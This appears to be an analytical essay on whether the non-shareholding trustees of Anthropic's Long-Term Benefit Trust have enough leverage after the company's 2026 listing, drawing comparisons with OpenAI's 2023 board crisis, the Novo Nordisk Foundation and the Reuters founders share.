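In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from the share price that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust. The trustees lost none of their own money. The court order makes it hard to say whether trustees with a personal stake would have kept fighting, but the case shows that people other than investors can exert a lot of pressure.

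### What scholars have said since the filing

Several scholars have questioned whether Anthropic's structure gives its overseers enough guidance. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argued in a July lecture that the structures of AI companies protect the discretion of people committed to a mission but do not determine how those people use it. After Anthropic filed its registration statement, he returned to the subject in a Fortune column, *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (2026), whose summary was "Anthropic's mission needs machinery".

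Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that what counts as socially responsible AI is "just really contestable". A trustee with no money at stake may therefore be sincere and still not know whether three more months of testing would help the public. Owning no shares removes one source of bias, but the trustees still need technical knowledge and some agreement on how much risk is too much.

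Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, is more concerned that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety. His point was about the trustees' power, but the prospect could also affect their motives, because people put less effort into a decision they expect others to reverse. NPR reports that dissolving the Trust would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders. If that is right, any one founder could prevent it, so the trustees have less reason to give up in advance.

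The trustees' lack of shares would be especially useful if Anthropic linked employees' pay to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more stock if their company meets its safety targets and less if it doesn't. Somebody would have to decide whether the company had met the targets, and a board that had drifted from the mission might be too generous. The article suggests that an outside body like the Trust would be the most trustworthy judge.

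Trustees who owned no stock would gain nothing from granting generous awards. They would also have to examine the company's safety work regularly, which would partly answer the economists' worry that trustees have no reason to watch closely. The main difficulty is that such awards usually depend on results over three years, and some dangers from AI might take much longer to appear.

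## Does having no stake leave an overseer with less leverage?

A trustee can judge a danger correctly and still lack leverage, the ability to make Anthropic do something it would rather not do. The trustees would need leverage against people with billions of dollars at stake. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust exists so that somebody can oppose "massively incentivized stakeholders" when necessary. The commenter thought this so difficult that even well-meaning lawyers might draft an agreement that left the trustees powerless in practice.

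Owning shares is the usual way to get leverage, because shares tend to bring votes, money and managers' attention. But a company can give an overseer some of these without shares, and other kinds of leverage don't come from shares.

### The parts of leverage

These ratings of the Trust at the time of the listing are rough judgements:

| Source of leverage | The Trust's position | Does equity supply it? |
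|---|---|---|
| Votes | Strong: four of seven board seats, one of which needs an additional approval | Usually, but a company can grant votes without it |
| Money and staff | Weak: no income and no known staff | Yes, if the owner can sell shares or collect dividends |
| Information | Fair: a right to ask, with exceptions | Only a little; board seats and contracts matter more |
| Allies among staff and investors | Untested, probably weak | It helps with investors, less with staff |
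| Threats that others believe | Mixed: acting costs the trustees no money, but others may undo it | Sometimes, though a large stake can have the opposite effect |

The Trust's votes are its strongest source of leverage. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that, according to the prospectus, these votes don't depend on an economic stake and Anthropic can't dilute them, so the Trust keeps its four seats however much money Anthropic raises.

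The trustees are weakest on money. To win a public fight over a director, they would need lawyers, technical experts and somebody to deal with the press. They can ask Anthropic for resources, but in a dispute they would be asking the managers they were opposing. A fixed budget, agreed in advance and held in an account that Anthropic couldn't freeze, would solve most of the problem. thezvi gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so $10 million a year for the trustees would equal about 80 minutes of sales.

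Owning shares in a company gives an investor little extra information about it. An investor with 1% of a listed company mostly reads the same reports as everyone else, and very large owners learn more mainly because they put their own people on the board. The Trust's contractual right to ask questions gives it better access than most shareholders have, but worse than a director's.

The trustees' ability to win allies is the hardest part of their leverage to judge in advance. Investors have some reason to believe that a large owner wants the company to do well if it loses money when they do, and the trustees can't offer them that reassurance. Employees may care more about their colleagues, their leaders and the purpose of their work, and an owner has no special claim on their loyalty.

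### Why OpenAI's board lost

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit had nearly all the legal power an overseer could have. They controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive by majority vote. According to Time, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Most of the six directors held no equity in OpenAI. On 17 November four of them voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

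Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and employees were about to sell some of their shares at roughly that price. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Within days it had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. TheWrap reported that companies that had built products on OpenAI's GPT-4 looked for a second supplier, and Anthropic was ready to supply them. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

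The OpenAI board had power over only one company, and the staff could leave and carry on with much the same work at Microsoft. If they had gone, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI's name and contracts but would have had almost nobody to run the business. Nobody outvoted the board or showed in court that it had broken the law.

Money clearly mattered to the employees, since a collapse would have cost them their share sale. But some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs or anger that the board had explained so little, and the letter, which nearly everyone signed, isn't enough to tell these motives apart. Altman held no shares in OpenAI directly, so he had no more of a direct stake than most of the directors he defeated. His advantage was the support of the employees and of the company that supplied the computers.

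Equity probably would not have saved OpenAI's board. If the non-profit had owned a quarter of the company, it would have had about $20 billion to lose and might have given in sooner. Cash would have been more useful, for example to guarantee employees' pay during the dispute. Better preparation would also have helped. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and it had not told the staff or Microsoft enough to win them over.

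The OpenAI board's defeat was partial. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and he accepted an outside investigation. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote that such self-regulation would "end up unenforceable" without outside oversight, and that governments had to play an active role.

Dario Amodei told Time that Anthropic's checks and balances made it much harder for something like OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman to happen there. They probably do make a sudden dismissal harder, because the trustees have to work through directors. But OpenAI's board lost because too few people would accept its decision, and extra steps before a decision would do little to change that unless the trustees used the time to win support.

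### How Novo Nordisk's foundation won

Two years later another overseer, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, got the new directors it wanted with much less trouble. Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, had lost more than half its market value since mid-2024 and had already replaced its chief executive. The foundation holds about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, because many of its shares carry ten times as many votes as the ones the public can buy.

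Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that its board and the foundation had failed to agree on the board's membership. The board had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Helge Lund, the company's chair, said the board had decided to call a shareholders' meeting after considering the foundation's control of most of the votes. Lund and six of the other seven directors elected by shareholders would not stand again. The one who stayed, Kasim Kutay, runs the foundation's investment company. The four directors elected by employees also kept their seats.

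The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) named its candidates the same day. It proposed that its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also chair the company. He had joined the board as an observer when the chief executive changed, according to Fortune (2025). Novo Nordisk (2025) confirmed his election in the results it published on 14 November, 24 days after the first announcement.

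The foundation won this dispute because it had the votes, as Lund said. Its 77% would have been enough even if it had owned none of the capital. Its wealth helped less directly. Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments, has its own board and professional staff, so the foundation didn't have to rely on Novo Nordisk's managers to tell it how the business was doing or to find new directors. Other investors had lost money too, and they had some reason to think the foundation wanted the same recovery, even if they disliked seeing every independent director leave at once.

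The foundation also faced weak opposition. Novo Nordisk had announced 9,000 job cuts a month earlier, and the old board had few obvious defenders. Its directors could not threaten, as Altman could, to take most of the staff with them. In a safety dispute at Anthropic, the trustees would probably face much stronger opposition, because they would be interfering with a successful company to prevent an accident that might never happen.

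Still, the Novo Nordisk case weakens the common argument that the Trust can do little because its trustees don't make day-to-day decisions. Novo Nordisk's foundation doesn't make the company's day-to-day decisions either, and it replaced most of the board in less than a month. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a version of this argument from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He told The Verge that he did not have "strong hopes" for the Trust because the trustees can't make such decisions.

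The trustees could act even faster, since they can remove a Class T director without a shareholders' meeting. They also don't need shares to keep a list of candidates. But while the foundation had its candidates ready on the day the old directors said they would leave, the Trust left one of its seats empty for more than four months in 2026.

### The Reuters trustees and the 15% limit

Novo Nordisk's foundation has both votes and shares, so its success can't show how much votes achieve alone. The news agency Reuters is a closer parallel to the Class T share. In 1941 its owners adopted principles that required independence and freedom from bias and barred any single interest from dominating the agency. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave one special "founders share" to a new company run by trustees. The share was a means of control rather than an investment, and it allowed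 the trustees to limit every shareholder to 15% and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution.

According to the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), as the trustees' company is now called, the trustees defeated several attacks on Reuters' independence by refusing absolutely to relax its 15% limit on shareholdings. The limit was effective partly because the trustees had to do so little. If a shareholder went above it, that holding lost its votes until Reuters' board had sold the excess, so a hostile buyer had to persuade the trustees to change the limit. At Anthropic, if managers and directors want to release a model, the trustees have to act to stop them.

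In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, proposed to buy Reuters for about $17 billion. The Thomson family controlled Thomson through its holding company, Woodbridge, and would control the combined business too. *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008), published on The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, put Woodbridge's voting interest at about 54% soon after the deal closed. That was more than three times the limit, and the trustees allowed it by exempting the family.

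In return, Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles and not to pass its shares to anyone who hadn't made the same commitment, unless the trustees consented. The trustees review how Woodbridge plans to vote on each shareholder resolution and can require it to vote differently if the plan conflicts with the principles. If Woodbridge sells its stake down to 35% or less, the trustees regain their old rights. In 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business to funds managed by Blackstone, the trustees also gained the right to block any sale of the news business.

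Thomson would have had much less reason to promise any of this to trustees who couldn't stop the takeover. But the trustees didn't feel entirely free to stop it. By their own account, they trusted the family's assurances and thought the takeover would secure Reuters' finances. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a later chair of the trustees, said in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), "We could have said no," but he thought Reuters would then have continued "down the drain". David Ure, a former executive director of Reuters, replied that the sale may well have been right but had not been a fire sale.

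According to Ellemann-Jensen, trustees with no money at stake approved the takeover because refusing might have ruined the agency they were supposed to protect. One of their principles requires Reuters to keep its leading position in the news business. An overseer can therefore need a company to succeed without owning any of it. Anthropic's trustees may be in the same position. If they believe Anthropic has to stay near the front of the industry to influence it, they will hesitate to do anything that might make it fall behind.

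It is hard to tell how much the Reuters trustees' remaining powers have achieved since then. Ellemann-Jensen said in 2013 that he would recommend blocking any sale of the editorial business. Ure compared such powers to nuclear weapons, "best left implicit", and argued that a well-run, growing business protects the principles better. He has a point, because the trustees were strongest when Reuters was doing well and did not need a rescuer.

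The agreements behind the Reuters arrangement are public, so a journalist can check what the trustees may refuse and what the company must tell them. The company must also let the trustees consult its board before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief. Similar terms for Anthropic's head of safety testing would give Anthropic's trustees advance warning of a removal, even if they owned no stock.

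### A stake can make a threat less believable

A threat works only if its target believes it. Suppose an overseer tells Anthropic's managers that it will publicly remove two directors unless they delay a model, and everyone expects the removal to cut the company's value by $150 billion. A foundation that owned a quarter of the shares would lose $37.5 billion by going ahead, and managers who knew this might refuse to delay the model. The trustees would lose no money, so managers could not rely on a financial loss to deter them.

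A large owner can also threaten to sell, which the trustees can't do with the Class T share. But an owner who sold a quarter of a company in a hurry would push down the price of the shares they had yet to sell, and would have less influence afterwards.

A small stake avoids most of this trouble. An overseer with 1% of Anthropic would have $15 billion at the listing valuation, enough to pay for any staff it wanted, and would lose only $1.5 billion in the example above. The trustees lack money, and an endowment in cash or government bonds would supply it better than shares, because it would pay for the same staff and would not shrink when Anthropic's share price fell.

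Trustees without a stake lose no money by carrying out a threat, but other people can lose a lot, and they can resist. During OpenAI's crisis, the press reported that Toner had told executives the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. This was quite believable coming from a director without shares, but it didn't frighten the staff into accepting the board's decision, because they had somewhere else to go.

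### Who would side with Anthropic's trustees?

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). With NPR's estimate for employees and Zinner's ownership figures for Amazon and Google, the possible losses from a safety dispute look like this:

| Group | Approximate value of stock | Loss if the price fell 10% | Power in a dispute |
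|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | $150 billion | $15 billion | Direct the Class F share |
| Employees | $232 billion | $23 billion | Hold Class E votes; can threaten to leave |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $22 billion | Supplies computing power |
| Google | $200 billion | $20 billion | Supplies computing power |
| Trustees | None | None | Elect and remove four directors |

The founders and the employees, who together can apparently overrule the Trust, would both lose billions if the trustees caused a fall like this. Employees would lose more than $4 million each on average, though most have far less stock than the average. These losses are the main reason to doubt that the trustees would find many allies.

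On the other hand, Anthropic's share price moves that much anyway. The Korea Times reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $88.91 by the end of the second, a 20% drop without any dispute about safety. Employees who have been through this might not turn against the trustees over a temporary loss half that size.

Anthropic's employees might also find it harder to leave together than OpenAI's would have. A rival would have to compete with pay packages that have made many of them rich, and the shares they kept would lose value if thousands of colleagues left at once. But signing a letter that threatens to leave doesn't require them to give up pay or shares, and OpenAI's employees got what they wanted without leaving.

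The founders have the same difficulty. Their stock would probably be worth much less if they left. If five of the seven left, they would also start the process that ends the Class F share, and about 18 months later the trustees would be in a stronger position. Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI to lose, so people had less reason to doubt that he would leave. Anthropic's founders would find it harder to make that threat because they own so much of the company.

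Employees who joined because they worried about AI are the trustees' most likely supporters, but some may leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. People who resign can still criticise Anthropic in public, but they can't persuade colleagues from the inside when the trustees need support.

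Amazon and Google resemble Microsoft in 2023, since they supply computing power and own a lot of stock but have little or no say in electing the board. They may have less reason to intervene than Microsoft did. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them, so all three would get this money even if Anthropic delayed a model. Google also develops competing models, so a delay might help that business even as Google lost money on its Anthropic shares. Any of the three could still offer jobs to unhappy Anthropic employees.

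Anthropic is also much better able to survive a dispute than OpenAI was. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and the listing and private sale added more than $100 billion. A three-month delay would be expensive but would hardly ruin the company, so the trustees could insist on one without facing the choice that Ellemann-Jensen described at Reuters.

Trustees therefore have good reason to start with limited demands. OpenAI's board began with the most drastic step it could take, removing a popular chief executive, and left itself little room to compromise. Trustees who asked for a month of testing by outside experts would be much harder to portray as trying to wreck the company, and they could still remove directors if managers refused.

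Limited demands would not protect the trustees if the founders decided to overrule them. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the Trust and the founders together hold the real governance power, so outsiders either trust them to balance society's interests or they don't. Tangermann also reports that a former Anthropic employee didn't believe the Trust had any meaningful power, but the employee was anonymous and gave no reasons, so this is weak evidence.

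The Thomson family's promise to the Reuters trustees suggests how outsiders could depend less on trust. Woodbridge had most of the votes in Thomson Reuters and agreed by contract how it would use them. Founder LLC could similarly promise Anthropic's trustees not to support any change to the Trust for 90 days after they removed a director. OpenAI's employees and investors reversed the board's decision in four days, before most outsiders knew what the argument was about. In 90 days, Anthropic's trustees could publish their reasons, and employees could study the test results before they voted. The extra testing of the disputed model might also be finished by then.
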